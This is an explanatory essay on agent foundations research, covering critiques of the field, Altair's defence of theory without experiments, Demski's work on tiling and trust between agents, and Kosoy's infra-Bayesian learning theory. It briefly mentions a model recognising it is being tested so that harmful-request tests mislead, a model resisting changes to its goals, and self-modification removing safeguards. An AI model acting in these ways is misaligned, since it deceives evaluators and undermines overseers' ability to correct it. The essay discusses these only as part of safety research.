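Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, mainly training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted the work to continue at about its existing size, because few others would pay for it and continuing would produce evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI. He said attempts to use such descriptions on real systems were the most likely thing to raise his estimate. His version of the objection therefore supported keeping a small programme that tried to apply its work to real systems, rather than closing it.

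In reply, Soares said AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent, since engineers use it to justify machine learning methods. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there was a precise theory to find. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, credits him with introducing that phrase for "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they have no simple equation for an organism's fitness based on its more basic traits. If intelligence is like fitness, mathematicians who look for its laws may produce elegant equations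 that describe something other than intelligence. Ngo later restated the disagreement as one about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can teach people about the AI systems that worry them.

One reader answered Ngo with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles, and the other that no simple rule will ever describe them. The first group is wrong, but its successors find the right curve. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe with equations. He argued that sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors predicting which companies will succeed, learn more by trying things than by looking for equations.

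An inexact concept can still be central to a science, as fitness is to biology. Some defenders of agent foundations want only to become less confused about AI, which may not require equations. But Soares and Fallenstein had more ambitious goals, including an exact formula for the best action, and Ngo's doubt applies directly to those.

In an online discussion in 2025, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He gave no reasons there, so his reversal is little evidence about whether rationality has precise laws, but critics who quote his earlier remarks can no longer claim his support.

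### Altair's defence

That discussion concerned the most direct defence of doing this research without experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argued that the field is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, whereas Altair wants to understand something in the real world. But he works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help. Being asked for one feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

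Altair gave two reasons for not relying on experiments. First, the agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks powerful ones would be deadly by default, so the danger of building one to observe would outweigh what people learned. He also thinks today's AI models do not show the phenomenon he is studying. Second, he thinks the field does not lack data. Chemists had to run experiments because everyday observation is compatible with many different laws of matter. With AI, he argues, the laws are already known, since people wrote the learning algorithms and understand the mathematics of computation, but nobody knows what behaviour will follow from them. He therefore expects the answers to be implicit in what people already know, just as the truth of a conjecture is implicit in the axioms.

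A comment beneath the post attacked both reasons. The commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety, pointed out that Altair has two kinds of agent to study, people and current AI models, and that the models are easy to test. They asked why, if his theory applies to neither, anyone should expect it to apply to the first powerful AI, and quoted Soares's own prediction that the first such minds would be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. The commenter also said that Altair does not know how far, and in which respects, the systems people want to align behave like agents.

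That question is the strongest part of the criticism. Someone who knows a network's learning algorithm and internal arithmetic still doesn't know which features of its behaviour a theory of agents would capture. Perhaps these could be deduced in principle, but nobody has a method for it, and observing the network is much quicker.

Altair replied that the commenter had read too much into his remarks. He had used "experiments" to mean work that involves training neural networks, not every form of contact with reality. He said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he will look for concrete ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. He did not have such a theory after a little more than three years, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. He added that the entire purpose of the research was to reduce the risk from AI.

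This makes his position more reasonable, but it also means he concedes that there is nothing to test yet. The commenter went too far in claiming that theorists who don't experiment have no way to find out that a theory is wrong. The five-and-ten problem shows by proof alone that one plausible agent design makes a bad choice. But proof can only show that a definition fails on its own terms, not that a consistent definition describes the AI systems people build.

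### The comparison with string theory

Another participant compared agent foundations with string theory, the attempt to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has criticised string theorists for studying the smallest scales and the earliest moments of the universe, where no experiment can reach. The participant thought that agent foundations researchers do something similar by reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. In the participant's view, both groups adjust their models to fit known facts and predict nothing that anyone can test soon. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to run experiments one day.

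Altair answered that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic asked to see the predictions, and said the field's persistent failure to connect its models with real systems had made him doubt the models' relevance. Altair also objected that most researchers in the field do not work by reasoning about idealised superintelligence.

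The comparison with string theory is too harsh on agent foundations in one respect. String theorists cannot test their ideas directly because no one can build a powerful enough accelerator, whereas anyone can run a language model. Altair does not use one because he thinks current models are the wrong subject, and that judgement will become harder to defend as AI systems carry out longer tasks on their own. The comparison is too kind in another respect, because string theorists have to reproduce a large body of precise measurements of particles and forces. Theorists of agency have no comparable measurements to match, so they can more easily go wrong without noticing.

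One participant had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at continuing sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, which favours the outputs of short programs. He reported that they did when tested. He also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar task improved its later prediction of text. He called the connection very loose, but it is the kind of link Dewey said he could not find, from an idealised theory to a measurement on a neural network. However, Solomonoff's theory concerns prediction, and the result does not show that anyone can describe a network's goals in the same way, or that doing so would make the network safer.

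### Whether Turing's case is typical

Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair doubts that any experiment helped Turing write his 1936 paper. He thinks people in the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, could have developed the theory if they had needed to.

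The history mostly supports him, though not his claim that Turing was trying to build better computers. Turing was answering a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement follows from a set of axioms. At the time, a "computer" was usually a person who did sums. Turing considered how such a person reads a symbol, writes another, moves along the page, and keeps only a limited amount in mind. He turned this into a simple imaginary machine and proved that no such machine could decide this for every statement. He also described a single machine that could imitate all the others, which is the principle behind modern computers.

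Turing could check his definition of computation against Alonzo Church's, which took a completely different approach. He showed that the two definitions picked out exactly the same functions. When people arrive at the same concept from different starting points, the concept is probably not an accident of one person's taste. Logical induction has some evidence of this kind, because it turned out to have desirable properties that no one had aimed for. There is no such evidence yet for agency as a whole, and Altair says that the field is still working out which mathematical objects to use.

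Turing's theory also fits computers partly because engineers built them with the abilities he had described. Nobody builds a neural network to match a definition of an agent; training keeps whatever reduces its errors.

Altair's other examples support his argument less well. Nuclear physicists got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first attempt, but before the first reactor, Enrico Fermi's team built a series of piles too small to sustain a reaction and measured how neutrons multiplied inside them. They experimented on weak versions of the thing they feared, which is roughly what the long comment asked Altair to do. Cosmologists cannot rerun the early universe, but they have many observations of what it left behind. The theory of quantum computing came before the machines, but it relied on physics that experimenters had tested for decades.

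The commenter suspected that computation is a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical form, and that people remember it for that reason. No one has found such a form for consciousness, for example. Another participant replied with a list of concepts that began as pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's idea that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. This participant argued that most experiments fail too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. But people found out that Einstein and Schrödinger were right by testing their ideas. The success rate matters less than having some way to tell the successes from the failures, and Turing's case is unusual because so much of the evidence that he had succeeded came from comparing his work with Church's.

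### What would count as evidence

The critics' case would be weaker if theorists used a result about agents to predict something surprising about a trained network before anyone observed it. For example, they might predict the conditions under which a model resists changes to its goals, then find that it resists only under those conditions. Dewey set a lower standard, asking only that someone use a complete theoretical description to explain or fix a fault in a real system. Agreement between several independent definitions of an agent would also help the theorists, though it would show only that the concept was natural, not that neural networks fall under it.

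Altair's claim that today's models are the wrong subject can be tested too. If a regularity established in current systems broke down in more capable ones, and theorists had predicted where, that would be good evidence that experiments on weaker systems miss something the theory captures. If no theorist had predicted the breakdown, it would show only that the experiments were unreliable.

Evidence against the theory is harder to define, because theorists can always say that a system that does not fit is not yet a real agent. They could prevent this by stating beforehand which systems the theory covers. If capable AI systems that plainly pursue goals over long periods still did not behave as the theory requires, the critics would be right about the method as well as the pace. A continued lack of testable claims would also count against the theory, but by Altair's own estimate it would be surprising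 only after several more years.

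## Abram Demski's case for continuing work on trust between agents

Of the researchers who left MIRI in June 2024, Abram Demski has explained most fully why he carried on. Late in 2024, in a call for research partners titled *Seeking Collaborators*, he conceded to critics that theorems about trust were a long way from offering concrete advice about real systems. But he disagrees with them about what is holding alignment back. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that the bottleneck is confusion about the relevant concepts, including human values. If he is right, someone could run many experiments on an AI system and still not know which results would justify trusting it.

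### What it means for one agent to trust another

Demski's main programme is tiling, which he treats as part of the wider question of when one intelligence can trust another. An agent that can rewrite itself will keep a safeguard only if it is content with what its future self will do under that safeguard.

When a reader asked whether tiling meant something like faithful copying, Demski answered that it requires preserving only some properties, so an AI might keep the ones that matter for safety and change everything else. The hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself on the basis of general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

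*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a precise definition of trust between agents. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, so it is easy to satisfy if the list leaves out the ones the agent would want to make. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

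Demski's definition of trust applies to several relationships. If an AI trusts its later selves, its safeguards last. Whether people can trust an AI depends on whether they would have cause to wish they had built it differently, which is close to the alignment problem. An AI that trusts people is content to let them act, even to switch it off, and this is a large part of corrigibility. The definition also provides a test of decision theories, because a theory that recommends replacing itself with another fails by its own standard.

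### How Löb's theorem gets in the way

Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act on proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it has found a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, but it can prove that any action the successor takes will have a safety proof in T. To approve the successor, the agent must also infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

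Write P for the claim that some action is safe and □P for "T proves P". The agent needs T to prove □P → P. This looks harmless, since anyone willing to act on T's proofs already believes it. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P. The derivation is short:

1. Self-reference makes it possible to write a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P".
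2. If T proves L, then T also proves "if T proves L, then P". T can check its own proofs, so it proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this whole argument, so T proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption T proves □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
5. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L. With step 3, it proves P.

The derivation is the same whichever action P is about. An agent whose theory allowed the step for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. If its theory also proves that poisoning a reservoir is unsafe, the theory contradicts itself. An agent whose theory allows the step only for actions it has already proved safe gains nothing by delegating. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025, Demski summarized the discouraging reading of the theorem as the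 claim that an agent can have trust only where it already has belief.

The problem extends beyond programs that search for proofs. The derivation needs only self-referential sentences and three ordinary assumptions about knowledge. One of them is that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief include these assumptions and become inconsistent when agents can reflect on themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of those logics. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

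### Three generations

An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, and T2 extends T1 in the same way.

The first agent reasons in T2 and designs a child that acts only on proofs in T1. T2 includes the principle that whatever T1 proves is true, so the first agent can conclude that any action T1 proves safe is safe, and it approves the child. The child reasons in T1, which includes the same principle about T0, so it can approve a grandchild that acts only on proofs in T0. But T0 has no such principle about its own proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving one, so the grandchild cannot approve a successor like itself.

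Each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, the child can prove that arithmetic is consistent, but the grandchild cannot. Faster hardware would let the grandchild find its proofs sooner but would not let it prove anything new. The ancestor needs one more principle for each added generation, so a thousand such generations require a thousand principles, and the line still ends. An agent that improves itself should instead gain proving power.

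### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling also offered two ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes each as an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can use a proof to justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power chosen in advance. Similarly, the numbers 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on keep falling but never drop below 1.

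Trust along an endless chain of agents also creates a danger, which MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button, but may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the successor will ensure this. If every agent has that proof, each leaves the job to the next and nobody presses the button.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposed a more cautious arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act, and the first acts on its conclusions. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. This replaces the problem with an easier one, but the restricted machine is less useful, because a successor is meant to act independently.

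Another approach is to change what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor explored an agent that looks for a proof that a safety proof will exist, instead of proving safety directly. A successor that acts only on proofs in T easily meets this requirement, and the agent never has to infer P from □P. The agent then acts as though T were reliable without proving that it is, much as people do with arithmetic. Whoever builds the agent still needs their own good reasons to rely on T.

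Demski has lost interest in this family of solutions. He finds probabilistic results strong enough, and the solutions to the probabilistic problem look much less suspicious to him. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. A forecaster can be almost sure her estimates are accurate and still put the chance of snow in July at one in a thousand, because trusting her estimates gives her no reason to expect snow. Armstrong's observation removed the obstacle, but he did not prove that any particular agent would trust its successors.

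One reason for the delay was that probability theory lacked logic's tools for self-reference, so a probabilistic agent could not easily represent itself. At MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein supplied such tools with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about any computation, including computations that consult the oracle. An agent with such a device can foresee what its successor will do, which makes trust easy. But no one can build the device, and without it an agent cannot foresee what a smarter successor will do.

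### Demski's theorems

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to prove that a probabilistic agent would choose not to modify itself. They started from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

A standard puzzle shows why this matters for tiling. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have paid the $10 on heads. Someone who has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so an agent that follows one of the usual decision theories refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could. Its theory therefore does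 not tile. A UDT agent already pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses its response to every possible situation at once. It assumes a fair world, where results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes self-modification can then be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification never has an advantage. They called this result not very satisfying. One giant calculation makes every decision, so no part of the agent has to trust another, and no real machine could perform the calculation.

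The second theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time, and this agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent is 80% sure that its other press is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red, although pressing green both times would have paid more. Such an agent might want to change how it decides. The theorem excludes these cases by assumption, and the paper acknowledges that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

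The third theorem is the main result. The agent knows which rule it will follow later but not which action the rule will pick. Suppose it could change itself now so that it must take a certain action later. Making the change is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then taking that action anyway. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of a harmless act now and any act later. The agent believes its own rule will do at least as well as that best combination, so it has nothing to gain from the change.

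This narrowly meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. The theorem allows only changes that affect a single response and do not trigger further changes. The agent must also either accurately estimate or overestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and called it almost a violation of the condition. They described all three results as mathematical sketches.

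To improve on them, they need an agent with limited time to think, whose beliefs get better as it reasons. Logical induction was the obvious framework, and Sam Eisenstat, a colleague of Demski's from MIRI, had already used it to obtain a limited tiling result. But an updateless agent acts on its starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's starting beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has not yet had time to think. Demski and Martín Soto specified a version of UDT for such an agent, but by Demski's account it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

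Demski and colleagues illustrated their goal with a variant of Omega's game. The coin may be biased, and Omega first shows the player some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the player would do after seeing those tosses, the player should learn from them and pay whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the player might have seen, the player should ignore them and always pay. Similarly, a good updateless agent would use what it has worked out by thinking unless it had a good reason not to. Nobody has yet found conditions that guarantee this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the new information comes from thought.

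### The work since then

In January 2026, Demski reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he had published a second paper, "Communication & Trust", which he considered an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In the second, any action may disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent can only assign a probability to that happening. This makes the theory more realistic, since a robot can damage its own wiring while doing something else.

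He also no longer works alone. In 2024 he knew of no other earlier tiling researchers still working on the problem. In January 2025 he took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors. The group presented an overview of its work on 24 April 2025, which it advertised in *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, and has continued to hold weekly meetings open to outsiders. Grants and donations funded his work in 2025 and 2026, putting him in a better position than a month after he left MIRI. He now bases much of his hope on Eisenstat's condensation, a theory of how concepts form.

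At least one work by others, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, builds on the 2025 theorem. It has no named author, and it is unclear whether anyone has reviewed it. It claims to prove that an agent's preference for self-modification can exceed zero by no more than the amount by which the agent misjudges its later choice. It also claims to prove that, under extra conditions, this error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Even if the proofs are correct, the agent could still have rare lapses, and a single permanent change could be enough to remove a safeguard. Demski and colleagues had noted a related limit, which is that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise because it never sees all the consequences.

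### Systems that do not reason by proof

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected in 2016 that real agents would not work by proving theorems, and Demski largely agrees. In a reply to a reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that expected value is a better way to think about how agents act, and that he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the system prove each of its actions safe. His 2025 theorems do not mention agents reasoning by formal proof. He still expects something like Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between AI systems. By Löb's theorem, two programs will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that both will, but a small difference in the theories they use can break this cooperation. He hopes that a related result, Payor's lemma, will adapt better to probabilities, though he has not yet turned it into a general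 way of making decisions.

His reply answers the narrow objection but leaves the critics' broader one, since an agent that maximises expected value is also an idealisation that neural networks may not fit. Demski's answer to the broader objection concerns the role of theory. In *Abram Demski*, a MATS profile for applicants to a mentoring programme, he argued that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it. The argument need not prove absolute safety, but it has to state its assumptions and connect them to its conclusion. He added that intelligent agents make it hard to generalise from observations, because they can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose. A model that refuses every harmful request in ten thousand tests may be harmless, or it may recognise that it is being tested. The results alone do not show which, so a researcher who relies on them is assuming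 something about the model.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experiments can replace theory, but it does not show that Demski's theorems supply the assumptions a safety argument needs, and he has not claimed that they do. He wrote that researchers could completely solve the problem of agents with limited time to think and still learn little about when people should trust AI. The existing results mostly concern AI systems whose values are fully specified, whereas people are unsure of their own values and disagree with one another. He wants to extend the theory to cover both uncertainty and disagreement, starting with an AI that serves people who do not yet know what they want, and suspects that this would solve corrigibility.

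The reader also asked whether alignment researchers need a theory of self-improvement, and suggested they might do better to study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while what the systems learn becomes powerful, as in current deep learning. Demski replied that when people do not understand the algorithms a system has learned, they cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Finding out whether networks contain such agents partly requires experiments, so this part of Demski's case for the theory depends on evidence from outside it.

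Another reader suggested testing definitions of trust on a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. Researchers would alter its code slightly so that it plays worse but keeps its objective, then let it modify itself. If it is a capable enough optimiser, it should try to turn itself back into the original. Researchers could then increase the difference between the two versions step by step. The first tests would show whether a definition of trust gives sensible answers where the right answer is known, but they would not test trust in anything unpredictable, because a person can check every position in tic-tac-toe.

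Demski has also started to connect his work to current systems by guessing what advice a finished theory would give to people who build language models, then proposing machine learning research based on the guess. By January 2026 he had found someone interested in running some of the experiments. He is also more hopeful about safety criteria that researchers could broadly agree on than about a single decisive use of a powerful AI. Companies might adopt such criteria, perhaps through regulation, so the theory could be useful even if the theorists never build anything themselves.

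### Secrecy and lost feedback

Demski attributes part of MIRI's slow progress to the lack of feedback on secret work. He also found it hard to see how such work could affect the future. At MIRI, he wrote, "there was always the idea" that something would happen once the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what that would be.

In 2018 MIRI began to keep most new results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. Soares explained then that research into the basis of reasoning might turn up ideas that speed up dangerous AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to publish. Demski agrees that some work should stay secret, roughly work that makes AI more capable in dangerous ways, but he says the line between such work and safety research is hard to draw. For example, a theory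 of tiling, which describes how an agent can safely improve itself, might help someone build a self-improving agent. The theorems are currently too idealised for that, so publishing them carries little risk, though the risk would rise if the theory became practical.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, at least for tiling. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper had been public since 2013 and "Logical Induction" since 2016, and outsiders could have worked on either, though few did. Demski's argument about secrecy fits the years after 2016 better. He said in *Seeking Collaborators* that the area had many unpublished results and ideas, including his research with Soto, and that he wanted to bring newcomers up to speed on them. Some of this material may have stayed unpublished only because nobody wrote it up. Either way, a newcomer in 2024 had to learn much of the subject from Demski in person.

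## Vanessa Kosoy's case for building on learning theory

Demski looked for better answers to the 2014 agenda's question about trust between agents. Vanessa Kosoy also wants a mathematical theory of agents, but she wants to base it on learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve and how much data and computing time it needs. She calls this programme the learning-theoretic agenda and pursues it at the Technion in Israel and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small grant-funded group.

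Kosoy gave her view of MIRI in December 2024, in a reply to John Wentworth's post about what had gone wrong in alignment research. She wrote that the broad goals of agent foundations are "load-bearing" for any serious approach to alignment. She described these goals as creating mathematical theory and tools for understanding agents, which is much looser than MIRI's list of problems.

Kosoy thought MIRI had made important progress but had missed an opportunity to do much more. She described it as something of an echo chamber, poorly organised and too proud to engage with earlier research. She said it had been "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", seeking problems that suited its tools instead of better tools. When a reader asked which research MIRI had neglected, she named learning theory, complexity theory (how much time and memory a computation needs) and control theory (how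 to steer a system by feedback). She added that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had pointed out a "not invented here" attitude in 2016, but that such an attitude reinforces itself.

She also called MIRI's extreme pessimism overconfident. She considers people's poor understanding of AI and agency a strong reason for pessimism, but also a reason to stay uncertain about everything, including how soon dangerous AI will arrive. She wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. MIRI's June 2024 notice was only about timing, but her complaint holds if people took it to mean something broader, and the confusion over "largely failed" suggests that some did.

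Filan (2022) introduced Kosoy in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* as a MIRI research associate who had come to alignment from software engineering. She wrote that she had mostly not felt comfortable criticising MIRI while it was paying her, though it never pressured her to keep quiet. She therefore knew the organisation well and had little to gain by attacking it. But the fault she stressed, neglect of learning theory, is also the best argument for her own programme, so her diagnosis is more convincing if the programme produces results that MIRI's methods did not.

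### The world that is not on the list

A Bayesian learner shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predict its observations. Each hypothesis is a complete description of how the world might work, and, as with Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, many of the method's guarantees fail if the true description is missing. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that a learner cannot guarantee that the true description is included by considering every possible world, because mathematicians have proved that a learner with no expectations cannot learn.

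Even in simple games, the true description of an opponent can be missing from those a learner considers. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine Alice and Bob playing a game repeatedly, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. To do well against every strategy in the class, Alice may need one from outside it, which makes Bob's assumption about her false. Widening the class may not help, because doing well against the added strategies can require a still cleverer one that is again outside the class. Researchers have made some progress with Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein's reflective oracles, but Kosoy and Pathak consider the general problem open.

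For example, suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that it can discover. Its first hypothesis is that the even bits are always 1 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 99%. Its second is that every bit is a fair coin toss. If the odd bits all turn out to be 0, the first hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.01, and the second gives it 0.25. Each pair therefore shifts the odds toward the second hypothesis by a factor of 25, and five pairs shift them by a factor of almost ten million. The agent becomes almost certain that the bits are coin tosses, and it abandons a true rule about the even bits because the hypothesis containing that rule was wrong about the odd bits.

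Adding a third hypothesis, in which only the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses, would save the agent's rule. But the designer would have to know beforehand which parts of the world to treat as random, and "fair coin" is still a definite claim about the odd-numbered bits. If someone else controlled those bits and offered slightly better than even odds on a 1, the agent would keep accepting the bet and could lose every time.

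### Planning for the worst distribution in a set

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, "the even bits are 1" is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 1, with no constraint on the odd bits. The set must also be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members.

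Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the value of a hypothesis as follows. For each action a, a hypothesis M supplies a set M(a) of distributions over the outcome o, and r(a, o) is the reward. The most that an agent who knows M can guarantee itself, on average, is

V(M) = max over actions a of [ min over distributions μ in M(a) of E_μ r(a, o) ],

where E_μ is the average under μ. The agent works out the worst case for each action and takes the action whose worst case is best. The same formula applies to whole policies, meaning plans that specify an action for every situation.

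Suppose that before each bit the agent may bet $1 at even odds that the bit will be 1, or abstain and earn nothing. In an even round, every distribution in its set makes the bit 1, so a bet is sure to win $1. In an odd round, the set includes a distribution under which the bit is certainly 0, so the worst case of betting is a loss of $1. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet only halves the worst-case expected loss. The agent therefore bets in even rounds and abstains in odd ones, which guarantees $50 over 100 rounds. If the odd bits all turn out to be 1, the agent misses another $50, but its hypothesis gave it no reason to expect that.

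That agent knew the right hypothesis from the start. For a learner, the measure of success is regret, or how much less it earns than it could have guaranteed itself with that knowledge. In Appel and Kosoy's definition, the regret over T rounds against a hypothesis M is

the largest value of T × V(M) − E[total reward],

taken over every way the environment could behave that is consistent with M.

If the agent doesn't know whether the even or the odd bits are reliable, it can bet in every round until it loses, then abstain only in rounds of the kind where it lost. If the even bits are reliable, it never loses in an even round and loses at most once in an odd round, so it earns at least $49 of the guaranteed $50. Over a million rounds, its regret is still at most $1. If the odd bits also turn out to be 1, it never stops betting and earns twice the guarantee.

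The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave unspecified. It still learns which hypothesis to use, and it can learn one that makes meteors rare, so it need not stay at home for fear of them. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis also does well when the environment is friendly. Its average reward roughly matches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

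An agent can have low regret by this standard and still earn very little, however, if the most accurate description of its world that it can learn guarantees very little. Other theorists usually use a harder standard, comparing a learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the easier one partly because earlier researchers had found decision problems of this type in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

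### Keeping to a plan after new information

An agent that reasons with sets of distributions needs a way to learn from observations, and the obvious way fails. A version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows why. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent is told that it is not yellow, must guess red or black, and gets $1 if the guess is right.

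Before the draw, the agent should plan to say "black". It then wins on every black or yellow ball, which is 60 of the 90 whatever the mixture. If it plans to say "red", it might win on only 30. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution in its set by the usual rule. There may be no black balls, so the worst-case chance of winning with "black" is now zero, while with "red" it is still one in three. The agent therefore switches to "red", even though its plan already covered this case.

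Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by attaching an extra number to each distribution. After an observation, the agent adds to that number the expected reward from the outcomes it has now ruled out. If the bag holds 40 black and 20 yellow balls, the number is 20/90 of a dollar, because the agent would have won on yellow. With this number included, "black" is worth 2/3 for every mixture and "red" is worth only 1/3 in the worst one, so the agent keeps to its plan.

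This resembles the updateless decision theory that Demski started from. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory series from 2025, extends the method to problems where someone predicts the agent's policy, such as Omega's coin game and Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller visible prize behind. An infra-Bayesian agent that faces the problem repeatedly can learn the best policy if the outcome depends on its policy in certain ways. Functional decision theory recommends the same choices but was proposed without a theory of how an agent could learn them.

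### The regret bounds of 2025

Until recently Kosoy had definitions and special cases, but no general account of which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper supplies much of that account by adapting the "decision-estimation coefficient", which Dylan Foster and colleagues had devised for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much an agent might be losing per round while several hypotheses still fit its observations almost equally well. If a small error in the agent's beliefs can cause only a small loss, the agent will either do well or notice that something is wrong.

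Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1, so that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They proved that a class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the error, provided the agent can also estimate outcomes well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn the class. These results leave much more uncertainty about how low regret can be than about which classes are learnable. In one of their illustrations, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). Leaving constants aside, the best possible regret after a million rounds is between 1,000 and about 32,000. For ordinary hypotheses, Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds nearly match.

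They also improved two existing regret bounds. The first is for linear bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In the linear version, the earlier bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space, and the new one grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The second is for tasks with several steps, in which an opponent may choose among the possible consequences of each action. The earlier bound for these tasks grew as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, and the new one grows as the square root.

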